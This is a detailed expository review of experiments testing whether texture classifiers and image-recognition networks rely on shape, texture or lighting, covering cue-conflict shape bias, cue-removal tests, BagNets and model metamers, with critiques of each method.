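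A low score on KTH-TIPS2 is weak evidence about invariance to lighting, because the test uses new samples under lights that were also in the training set. A classifier can therefore score well on CUReT and still do poorly on new samples. Neither test measures accuracy on a familiar sample under a light unlike any in the training set.

Cimpoi and colleagues later replaced the hand-designed filters with the convolutional layers of a trained network but still pooled the responses regardless of position. This improved on the best earlier results for many collections. Many newer collections consist of photographs from the internet, which are more varied and closer to practical uses. But as Cimpoi and colleagues acknowledge, these collections lack the systematic sampling of light and viewpoint found in CUReT and KTH-TIPS. A classifier's score on them therefore can't be broken down into successes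 under familiar and new lighting.

### Coverage and invariance

A classifier that relies on stored examples can fail even when a new lighting angle falls between the stored ones. Suppose two grey surfaces are folded into long ridges, like the ridged one in the earlier example. The sides of one tilt by 30 degrees and those of the other by 20. The contrast of each picture is the tangent of the tilt multiplied by the tangent of the lamp's angle from the front.

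| Surface | Lamp at 15° | Lamp at 30° | Lamp at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep ridges | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Shallow ridges | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Suppose a classifier measures only contrast and has stored the values for both surfaces with the lamp at 15 and 45 degrees. It will be right every time at those two angles. With the lamp at 30 degrees, the steep ridges have a contrast of 0.33. The nearest stored value is 0.36, which belongs to the shallow ridges, so the classifier labels the steep ridges as shallow. It also labels the shallow ridges as steep, because their contrast of 0.21 is closer to 0.15, a stored value for the steep ridges, than to the shallow ridges' own values of 0.10 and 0.36.

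Storing both surfaces at 30 degrees corrects these two errors but leaves others. At 37 degrees the steep ridges have a contrast of 0.44, which is still closest to the stored value of 0.36 for the shallow ridges, so the classifier mistakes them for shallow ones. A classifier that could estimate the angle of the lamp would not need the extra stored values. It could divide the contrast by the tangent of that angle and get 0.58 for the steep ridges and 0.36 for the shallow ones, wherever the lamp was (except directly in front, where both contrasts are zero). This division turns a pseudocue into a proper cue. Ho's observers failed to make this correction even with other objects in the scene to help them.

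Varma and Zisserman's histograms contain hundreds of numbers, so two materials are much less likely to be confused in this way. Covering all the possible lights is still difficult. One lamp with ten possible positions requires ten photographs of each surface, but two lamps can occupy those positions in 45 different pairs, and differences in strength add further combinations. The classifier also cannot calculate the histogram for a pair of lamps from the histograms for each lamp alone. The brightnesses produced by two lamps add up at each point of the surface, but the texton histograms do not, because the combined picture may contain edges that neither single-lamp picture had, or lack edges that both had.

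Coverage is enough when the lighting is known in advance, as in the tile factory. The distinction between coverage and invariance matters when someone takes high accuracy as evidence of how a system works. It also applies to deep networks that learn to judge lightness from scenes rendered under many lights, since training on more lights can produce either an invariant feature or better coverage.

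### Surfaces that need fewer examples

The number of lighting conditions a classifier needs to have stored also depends on the surface. Groen and colleagues, who found that the contrast statistics of some materials change much less than those of others, then tested whether people see the stable materials as more constant. They chose textures whose contrast statistics varied either a lot or a little across changes in lighting and orientation, and asked people whether two pictures showed the same texture. People said "different" more often for the textures with variable statistics.

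They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at single pictures. Responses to the variable textures differed mostly with the angle of the light, while responses to the stable ones differed with the texture shown. A simple measurement can therefore be nearly invariant for some surfaces but not in general. One stored photograph might be enough for a smooth, evenly coloured material, while deeply ridged bark might need many. However, the result is a correlation. Textures with stable contrast probably also have less relief, so their shadows and highlights would change less too, and people may not have been relying on contrast itself.

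Das and Geisler (2024), in *Self-supervised models of human texture-discrimination*, asked how well a few simple statistics can account for human texture discrimination without any stored examples of particular materials. They showed people two small greyscale patches, either at the centre of gaze or away from it, and asked whether both came from the same "stuff". The patches came from a wide range of textures, so people couldn't learn specific ones. Das and Geisler then built a model from features such as the brightness histogram, the power spectrum and the properties of edges. The model estimates how much these features usually differ between patches of the same texture and between patches of different textures, and applies one fixed rule to every pair.

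Using only two features, the model was right for 93% of pairs, and its pattern of performance broadly resembled people's. Das and Geisler also trained it without texture labels, treating patches of natural images as the same material if they were close together and similar in colour. The model learned the same rule. Since neighbouring patches usually belong to one surface, a visual system could in principle learn the rule without labels.

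The 93% can't be compared directly with the scores in Balas and Conlin's experiments, where the wrong choice was always a lookalike, whereas two textures picked at random often differ in something as plain as brightness or grain size. Das and Geisler also give no separate figure for pairs of patches under different lights. Neighbouring patches in a natural image usually share their lighting as well as their material, so learning a rule from them does little to make it ignore a change of light. The rule could treat bark in sun and bark in shade as different materials.

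## Testing networks with conflicting cues and with cues removed

A histogram classifier matches surfaces by design, but a deep network learns its rule in training, so researchers have to infer the rule from how the network classifies altered pictures. To find a network's cue preference, they put two cues that point to different classes in one picture and see which class the network chooses. They measure its cue reliance by removing a cue from ordinary pictures and recording how much accuracy falls. Most of these experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. The network is usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

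### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, designed the most widely used test of cue preference. They also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture, and the networks recognised these much less often than people did. The poor scores could mean that the networks needed texture, or only that the images were too unfamiliar, since networks tend to fail on any picture unlike their training photographs.

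To keep the pictures closer to photographs, the researchers used style transfer, which gives one picture the Gram-matrix statistics of another. They took shapes from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and textures from 48 other pictures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they often used a picture of many examples of the object, such as many bottles for the "bottle" texture. The four networks in the main comparison classified every source picture correctly.

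There are 256 ways to pair a shape category with a texture category. The researchers made five images for each pairing, or 1,280 in all, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category. They then counted the answers that named the shape's category, *n_s*, and those that named the texture's, *n_t*:

shape bias = *n_s* / (*n_s* + *n_t*).

If a network's answer matches the shape for 200 images, the texture for 600, and neither for 400, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. The 400 answers that match neither don't affect it.

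Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The networks, which date from 2012 to 2015, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A separate group still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore shape and answer by texture.

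Changing the training images can raise these low scores without changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer reliably indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81%. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test pictures, which makes it less likely that the network had just learned to undo one method's effects.

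The researchers also tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested it on the repainted pictures, the figure was 10%. ImageNet therefore contains much local information that predicts the class, and a network trained on it may have little need to learn overall shape. These results don't establish whether an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies by local information, and its shape bias is evidence about that only for pictures in which shape and texture disagree.

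### Is the contest fair?

Cue conflict works as a test only if the images contain both cues at comparable strength, without mixing them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images meet none of these conditions.

They checked whether the cues were separate by comparing which classes networks recognised in each type of image. If style transfer preserved shape, networks should recognise the same classes by shape in the conflict images as in silhouettes and line drawings. This was true mainly for the line drawings, which suggests that the conflict images keep fine contours better than overall outlines. Success on the textures also correlated with success on the pure shapes, so the textures probably contain some shape information, as a texture made of bottles would.

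The cues also vary in strength, since style transfer gives no direct control over how shape and texture are mixed. Kim and colleagues show one image in which elephant skin hides a keyboard and another in which clocks hide a bear. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. People got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore arise because people couldn't identify the texture.

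Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify two further problems. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence across the picture gets more evidence of texture than of shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Both problems would exaggerate the difference between people and networks.

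These flaws probably don't explain the whole gap between 96% and 22%. People and networks saw the same images, so if networks can name a texture that people can't, the two differ in what they pick up. It is much clearer that a gap exists than how large it is.

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Shape bias can also rise only because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

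Kim and colleagues also object to scoring networks on a short list of permitted answers. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat". When the researchers counted each convolutional network's top guess among all 1,000 classes, it matched the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the short list, for the same networks and images. People also had to choose from the short list, so using it for networks makes the comparison with people fairer, though it gives a less accurate description of how a network classifies an image.

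### Scoring each cue on its own

REFINED-BIAS, the replacement that Kim and colleagues propose, tests shape and texture separately instead of setting them against each other. Ten of its 20 categories, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive surface. For the shape categories, a program isolates the object in a photograph, blurs its interior, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture categories, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them. Each category has 300 source photographs. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

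The score depends on how high the right class comes in the network's ranking of all its classes. If *r_i* is the rank of the right class for image *i*, and there are *N* images, then

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r_i*.

If the right class ranks first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. The preference for shape is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

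An experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates why separate measures of shape and texture sensitivity are better than a single ratio. They reduced the precision of trained ResNets' weights in steps from 32 bits to 2. The networks' accuracy fell, yet their shape bias on the conflict images rose, as though they had come to rely more on shape. REFINED-BIAS gave a much more plausible result, in which sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both declined.

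The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict images but 0.49 on the new ones, which is no preference. Across ResNet-50s with different training, and across architectures, networks that were more sensitive to shape or texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. On the conflict images, shape bias had gone along with lower accuracy when only the training varied, but with higher accuracy when only the architecture did.

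To validate the REFINED-BIAS benchmark, the researchers predicted how five kinds of training would affect the preference for shape in 32 ResNet-50s. They expected four kinds, including training on images with conflicting cues, to increase it. They expected no change from adversarial training, which exposes the network to images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. The benchmark's results matched all five predictions. But on the conflict images, two of the four kinds expected to increase the shape bias had no significant effect, and adversarial training greatly increased it.

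This validation is rather weak because it compares the results with what the researchers themselves expected. It isn't obvious that adversarial training should leave shape preference unchanged, since a network that has to withstand small alterations might well rely more on large-scale structure. Also, two of the groups contained only three networks each, so a test could easily miss a real effect in them.

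The shape and texture sensitivities also come from different categories. A network might rank "hourglass" highly for an outline and "brain coral" poorly for a patch because it recognises hourglasses better, regardless of how it uses shape and texture in general. When the researchers included less distinctive categories, the results became mixed and statistically insignificant. White lines on black are also the kind of unfamiliar picture that Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to avoid. The 46% score suggests that unfamiliarity is a less severe problem here, but doesn't rule it out. REFINED-BIAS is better at measuring whether a network can recognise isolated cues than which cue it would follow in a photograph that contains both.

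### Filtering out some of the frequencies

Removal tests start from ordinary pictures with a known right answer. An early example is Jo and Bengio (2017), *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and a Fourier filter removes some of them. Jo and Bengio used one filter that removed the finest patterns and another that removed a random tenth of all the patterns, the same tenth from every picture. They chose filters that left the objects easy to recognise, though they judged this by eye and didn't test it on observers.

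They trained networks on each version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested each one on every version. The table gives the error rates for their deepest network, which had 200 layers.

| Trained on | Error on unfiltered pictures | Error without the finest patterns | Error without a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without the finest patterns | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
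| Without a random tenth | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on ordinary pictures made more than four times as many errors when the finest patterns were removed. A network trained without those patterns had an error rate of only 7.1%, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify them. The ordinary network therefore depended on fine detail it didn't need. Using 200 layers instead of 92 made little difference. The effect was similar but milder with photographs of house numbers, where the error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

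Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything more abstract, and suspected that it had become only superficially robust to those particular filters. They suggested that some other alteration might open a new gap, but did not look for one. Testing the network with a filter not used in training would help show whether their suspicion was right.

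### Removing shape, texture or colour

Fine detail includes sharp contours as well as texture, so a Fourier filter can't show which of the two a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed texture, shape and colour separately. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths away fur and grain but keeps strong edges. To suppress shape, they cut the picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the object's global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

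The study used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of its versions, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows how much accuracy people and some of the networks retained. DeiT and CLIP are both vision transformers, and CLIP learned from captioned pictures.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
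|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters when the researchers shuffled the small squares. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. An appendix describes the same figures as plain accuracies. If that is correct, the retained shares would be up to four points higher, but their order would be the same.

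The result counts against the idea that ResNet-50 classifies images by pooled statistics of small features. Shuffling doesn't change the inside of a square, and the squares in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. Features much smaller than that are disrupted only along the cuts, so their averages should hardly change, and a network that relied only on those averages should have kept most of its accuracy.

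However, cutting up a picture also adds a grid of false edges, which can itself lower a network's score. To test this, Burgert and colleagues laid the grid lines from a shuffled picture over the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the squares shuffled. The lines therefore caused a good deal of the drop, though shuffling caused much more. The lines had little effect on ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, which scored 91% with them and 35% with the squares shuffled.

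The choice of photographs may also have made the networks seem more robust to missing cues than they are. The researchers picked the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and these might contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 80% on the selected photographs. The drop could also be because distinguishing 1,000 classes is a finer task. The network kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, and removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of the classes.

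Reliance also varied with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images and on aerial images of scenes such as fields and housing. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, and the aerial ones more on texture. The claim that ResNet-50 relies on local shape therefore describes one architecture trained in one way on one kind of image.

### How much did each change remove?

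Burgert's comparison assumes that the bilateral filter removed about as much texture as the 6 by 6 shuffle removed shape, but the filter appears to have removed less, going by their own measurements. On scales where an untouched picture scores 1, the filter reduced texture to 0.52, while the shuffle reduced shape to 0.18. The two scales measure different things, so one can't simply adjust for the difference.

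Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the two kinds of removal comparable. They reason that accuracy falls both because the network relied on what was removed and because less information about the category remains. Comparisons of reliance should therefore hold the amount of remaining category information constant.

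Their index describes each picture by the strength of its wavelet responses, which measure structure at various scales and orientations, in 21 regions of the picture. A standard statistical procedure then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures. Let *z_i* be the resulting description of picture *i*, *μ_k* the average for category *k*, *n_k* the number of pictures in it, and *μ* the average over all pictures. The spread between categories and the spread within them are

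*S_B* = Σ_k *n_k* |*μ_k* − *μ*|²  and  *S_W* = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) |*z_i* − *μ_k*|².

Their ratio, *J* = *S_B*/*S_W*, is large when the categories form tight and well-separated groups. (The researchers add a tiny constant to *S_W* so as never to divide by zero.) The Semantic Degradation Index is the proportion of this separation that an alteration destroys:

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(clean).

Suppose one number describes each picture, with two cats at 1 and 3 and two dogs at 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so *S_B* is 36, *S_W* is 4 and *J* is 9. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, *S_B* drops to 16, *S_W* stays at 4, and *J* becomes 4. The index is then 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

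Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly without cutting it. They varied the strength of each and compared accuracy where the index was similar. All five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and co-workers had concluded.

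Much of the reversal could come from the change of operations rather than from the matching. At one representative setting of each operation, without any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. Only EfficientNet lost more to distortion, keeping 75% with blur and 73% with distortion. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, along with rotating the squares of the grid in place, and got much the same pattern as before. The likelier cause is therefore the change from cutting up the picture to warping it.

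Smooth warping bends contours but keeps neighbouring parts together, so much of the local shape may survive. Jiang and co-workers report that warping reduced one measure of shape to 0.22 and another to 0.02. These low values do not prove that warping removed shape, because the measures compare pictures point by point. The researchers show that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels also lowers both measures sharply without changing the object.

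Treating blur as the removal of texture is just as doubtful, because blur also softens every fine contour. In the same measurements, it reduced the two shape scores to 0.79 and 0.57. A network that relied entirely on crisp local outlines would also do worse on blurred images. The finding fits a reliance on fine detail, which Jo and Bengio's filter had already shown, but it doesn't establish that the detail is texture.

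The index has weaknesses because it depends on handcrafted features. Those features come from pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, whereas the researchers prepared the test pictures at 224 by 224, so blur that removes only the finest detail could harm a network more than the index reflects. The features also record which region of the picture each response came from, so warping can raise the index by moving a cat's ear into the next region, even though it is still plainly an ear. Both effects would make blur look more harmful than distortion at the same index, which is what the researchers found.

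The procedure that separates the categories could also give misleading results. It can use up to 512 combined features to sort only 800 pictures, so it may find differences that separate those pictures by chance. An alteration that disturbs these chance differences would raise the index without removing anything useful. Other ways of measuring the separation gave broadly similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring about the formula but less so about the features. A stronger check would repeat the comparison with several unrelated sets of features.

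Jiang and colleagues concede that their conclusions depend on the operations, networks, pictures and features they used, but their objection to comparing unmatched losses is sound. The removal tests so far support the claim that many convolutional networks depend heavily on fine detail and its local arrangement. They don't settle whether to call this a reliance on texture or on shape, partly because the two words overlap at that scale. The hairs in an animal's coat, for example, are small contours that together form a texture.

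### Networks trained with captions

CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, its results were closer to people's than those of any other network. With local shape disrupted, it kept 76% of its accuracy, the same share as people. The researchers suggest that captions direct a network's training towards meaning and away from low-level cues.

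Other results make the captions look less important. DeiT, which learned without them, kept 73% in the same condition. CLIP also learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so the amount and variety of data could explain such a small advantage. Jiang and colleagues found that CLIP kept 85% of its accuracy with blur and 86% with distortion at the representative settings. This was close to the average for all five transformers, including CLIP, which was 84% with either. The five convolutional networks averaged 68% with blur and 72% with distortion.

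Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, a public counterpart of CLIP. Only one of the three had a significant preference for shape on the conflict images, but all three did on REFINED-BIAS. All the versions they tested of DINOv2, a large network that learned from pictures alone, also had a significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, so evidently a network doesn't need to learn from captions to prefer shape on this benchmark.

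These experiments put a classifier on top of the image encoder. They don't measure how a chatbot would describe the same picture, because its language model could use the encoder's features differently than the classifier does.

### A high shape bias under a moving lamp

None of these tests compares one surface under two lights. A network could have a shape bias of 95%, like a person's, and still change its answers when the lighting changes. The conflict images show shape through contours, but a side lamp also creates contours wherever a shadow ends, and a network that relies on contours might respond to those too. Conversely, a network with a low shape bias might recognise bark by the spacing of its grain, which can stay the same when the light moves.

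A small loss after texture removal is no better as evidence. The uniformly grey surface with long ridges shows broad light and dark stripes under a side lamp and none under frontal light. A bilateral filter removes the grain but keeps strong edges, so it would leave the broad stripes largely intact. A network that identified the surface by its stripes would lose no accuracy in the removal test, but it would fail if the lamp were moved to the front.

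There is a little direct evidence that a network can have a strong shape bias without being robust to changes in lighting. Geirhos and colleagues tested their networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, two of which, brightness and contrast, resemble simple changes in lighting. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its error score was lower than the standard ResNet-50's for contrast (63.6 versus 71.4) but much higher for brightness (79.0 versus 56.6).

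Part of that increase probably reflects its lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, 60% compared with 76%. But a network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures, which had an accuracy of 75%, didn't improve for brightness either and scored 57.8. Changing the brightness of a finished photograph is also far milder than moving a lamp, because it doesn't move the shadows.

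## Testing networks with images they cannot tell apart

The tests described so far measure how a change chosen by a researcher, such as blur or a grid of shuffled squares, affects a network's answers. They can find only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. Another kind of test doesn't require researchers to guess the weakness beforehand. They synthesise pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph, then ask people whether they also see the two as equivalent. If a network responds in the same way to a photograph of a cat and to grey static, it ignores something that people need to see a cat.

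### Classifying scrambled photographs

The earlier tests of this kind concerned spatial arrangement. Gram-matrix synthesis scrambles the parts of an object in a photograph. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled this way. The network scored 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions, many of which people find very hard to recognise.

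The method favours VGG-16 because the synthesis matches features from a network of the same family. The test also doesn't work for newer architectures such as ResNets and DenseNets, because this kind of synthesis fails for them. Brendel and Bethge suggest that these deeper networks combine evidence from distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 does.

People can also name some scrambled objects. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports that observers could tell some categories apart even in the simplest texture versions, and did best with coarse categories, natural objects and colour pictures. A network's success on scrambled photographs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it sees differently from people.

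Brendel and Bethge also built networks that cannot use the arrangement of patches in an image. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace most of the three-by-three filters, so each value in the last feature map depends only on a small patch of the image. The network computes a score for every class from each patch, then averages the scores over all the patches. If four patches give "bicycle" scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the image's score is 1, wherever the patches are. An image of five separate wheels could therefore get a higher "bicycle" score than an image of a complete bicycle.

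Using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNets put the right class among their top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as accurate as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, they reached 87.6%, not far below VGG-16. Some of the highest-scoring patches were clear shortcuts. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

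Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNets by covering patches of an image one at a time, then all together. In a BagNet, if covering one patch lowers the class score by 2 and covering a distant one lowers it by 3, covering both must lower it by 5. VGG-16 behaved much like this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. The deeper networks behaved less like BagNets.

This complicates Burgert and colleagues' grid-shuffling test. ResNet-50's large loss of accuracy is evidence against a rule based on very small features, but not against one like that of a BagNet with 33-pixel patches. Such a patch fits inside a 37-pixel square at only five of 37 positions in each direction, or about 2% of positions overall, so shuffling would disrupt nearly all the patches the BagNet relies on. A patch that size can also contain a whole beak or eye, which most people would call local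 shape rather than texture.

### Finding the real object

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, tested whether people, networks and the brain can tell a natural photograph of an object from scrambled versions with similar features. People picked out the natural one easily. The researchers also built observer models, which make the same choice by picking the image whose responses differ most from the others'. Some models used the activations of trained networks, and others used brain scans of the regions of human visual cortex that respond selectively to object categories. Neither kind could find the natural photograph, although the models predicted how people categorised the objects.

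People see the difference at once, so the information must be available somewhere in the brain. Jagadeesh and Gardner found that the cortical signal became more selective for the natural object when they added a further readout with weights chosen for the particular image. Such a readout can ignore responses that vary for irrelevant reasons, just as one that used only grain spacing could separate bark from gravel. This result shows that the cortical responses contain some of the information needed to tell the images apart, but not that the brain uses such a readout or that one set of weights would work for every object.

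Recordings from monkeys gave a similar result. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* varied the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects while recording from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The responses carried information about both shape and texture. But when the paper used them to decide which of two pictures matched a third, they favored texture over shape as much as networks did. The paper suggests that further computation, perhaps after IT cortex, accounts for the difference.

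Some evidence makes late visual areas look less texture-like. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes using neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce objects. The advantage shifted gradually towards the object generator along the visual pathway. The generators also differ in architecture and training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the shift.

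These experiments matter for any comparison between a person's choices and a network's internal responses, because a person's choice comes after whatever readout the task requires. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, proposes that visual cortex provides a set of complex features, and that attention and the task determine which of them people select and combine. If so, a texture-like layer in a network may be a reasonable model of visual cortex, and the network's missing part is a later step that selects and combines features.

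### Making a model metamer

Scrambled photographs test only one property, arrangement, which researchers chose in advance. Model metamers avoid this restriction because the program that generates them matches every activation at its own position rather than matching averages, so the only remaining differences are those the network discards.

Networks discard information at many points. For example, a step that keeps the larger of two neighbouring values turns both (3, 1) and (3, −5) into 3, and later stages cannot recover the difference. Two images that produce the same activations at one stage therefore produce the same activations at every later stage, and the same answer.

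Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for many networks and stages. They first pass a photograph through the network and record its activations *A* at the chosen stage. They then pass in random noise, record its activations *A′*, and compute

‖*A* − *A′*‖ / ‖*A*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If *A* is (3, 4) and *A′* is (3, 3), the result is 1/5, or 0.2. As in Gram-matrix synthesis, the program then adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce this number, here in 24,000 steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

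The match is never exact, so each metamer must pass two checks. First, its activations must be far more similar to the photograph's, on three measures, than the activations of unrelated pictures are to each other. The researchers measured this baseline similarity on a million random pairs of pictures. Second, the network must put the metamer in the same class as the photograph.

The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Online observers saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Each observer saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its source. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified about 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the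 online observers did at least as well.

### What people could recognise

Metamers from early stages usually looked like their source photographs, and people named them easily. They recognized fewer metamers from deeper stages. Metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise, although the networks classified them as well as they did the photographs.

| Networks | Observers | Recognition of late-stage metamers |
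|---|---|---|
| Five standard networks | 22 | Near chance |
| Five networks trained on larger datasets | 21 | Near chance |
| Three self-supervised ResNet-50s | 21 | Close to chance |
| A self-supervised AlexNet | 23 | Close to chance |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet trained on repainted photographs | 21 | No better than with standard training |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 20 | Much better than standard, but below natural photographs |
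| Adversarially trained AlexNets | 20 | Much better than standard, but below natural photographs |

In each of the ten networks in the first two rows, the gap between people's accuracy and the network's widened significantly with depth (p < 0.0001). Neither more training data nor self-supervised training removed the gap. In self-supervised training, a network learns without labels, by giving similar responses to different crops of one picture. Its failure here is striking because it explicitly rewards invariance. Some self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but not at the final stage.

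Training on repainted photographs had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias, but it made no detectable difference to how recognition fell with depth (p = 0.98 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for AlexNet). A network can therefore follow shape when shape and texture disagree and still ignore most of what people need to recognise an object.

Adversarial training helped much more. Its effect size (partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1) was above 0.85 in every comparison with standard training. Training on random alterations of the same size did not help in the same way, so the benefit comes from training on alterations designed to fool the network. Even so, people never recognised the late-stage metamers as well as photographs. Their scores may also make the networks look better than they are, because someone choosing from 16 icons can often do better than chance with a badly distorted image.

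Feather and colleagues found little evidence that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones have more human-like invariances. Across 25 such networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of metamers was 0.31, which was not significant. The researchers also compared two modified AlexNets that were equally robust to adversarial changes. One blurred its feature maps slightly before shrinking them, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other began with filters modelled on area V1. People recognised the first network's metamers far more often, mainly at intermediate stages.

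### Why ask for a category?

In colour science, metamers are lights that have different physical compositions but look identical. The direct equivalent here would be to test whether people can tell a metamer from its original photograph, as in the oddity tasks with synthetic textures. Feather and colleagues tested recognition instead because they considered the stricter test unfair. People can use any visible detail to tell two pictures apart, including the exact position of a whisker, whereas most of these networks learned a single task. A network that had learned to recognise cats exactly as people do might still discard the whisker's position, so its metamers should look like cats but need not look identical to the original photographs.

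Failure on the easier recognition test is more informative because a network that fails it would also fail the stricter test. Someone who cannot recognise a metamer as a cat can certainly tell it from a photograph of a cat.

Passing means much less. A "network" that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself, yet it would have no invariance at all. Feather and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a model of human recognition. In terms of a network's response *f*, the metamer test examines the claim that

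if *f(x)* = *f(y)*, people put *x* and *y* in the same category.

A network is invariant to lighting if it responds identically to pictures that people assign to the same surface under different lights. Metamers, which are different images that produce the same response in the network, cannot establish this because they reveal only the differences that the network wrongly ignores. A network that stored separate statistics for bark under each lamp could pass a metamer test, since all its metamers could look like bark, even though its response to the same bark changed with the lamp.

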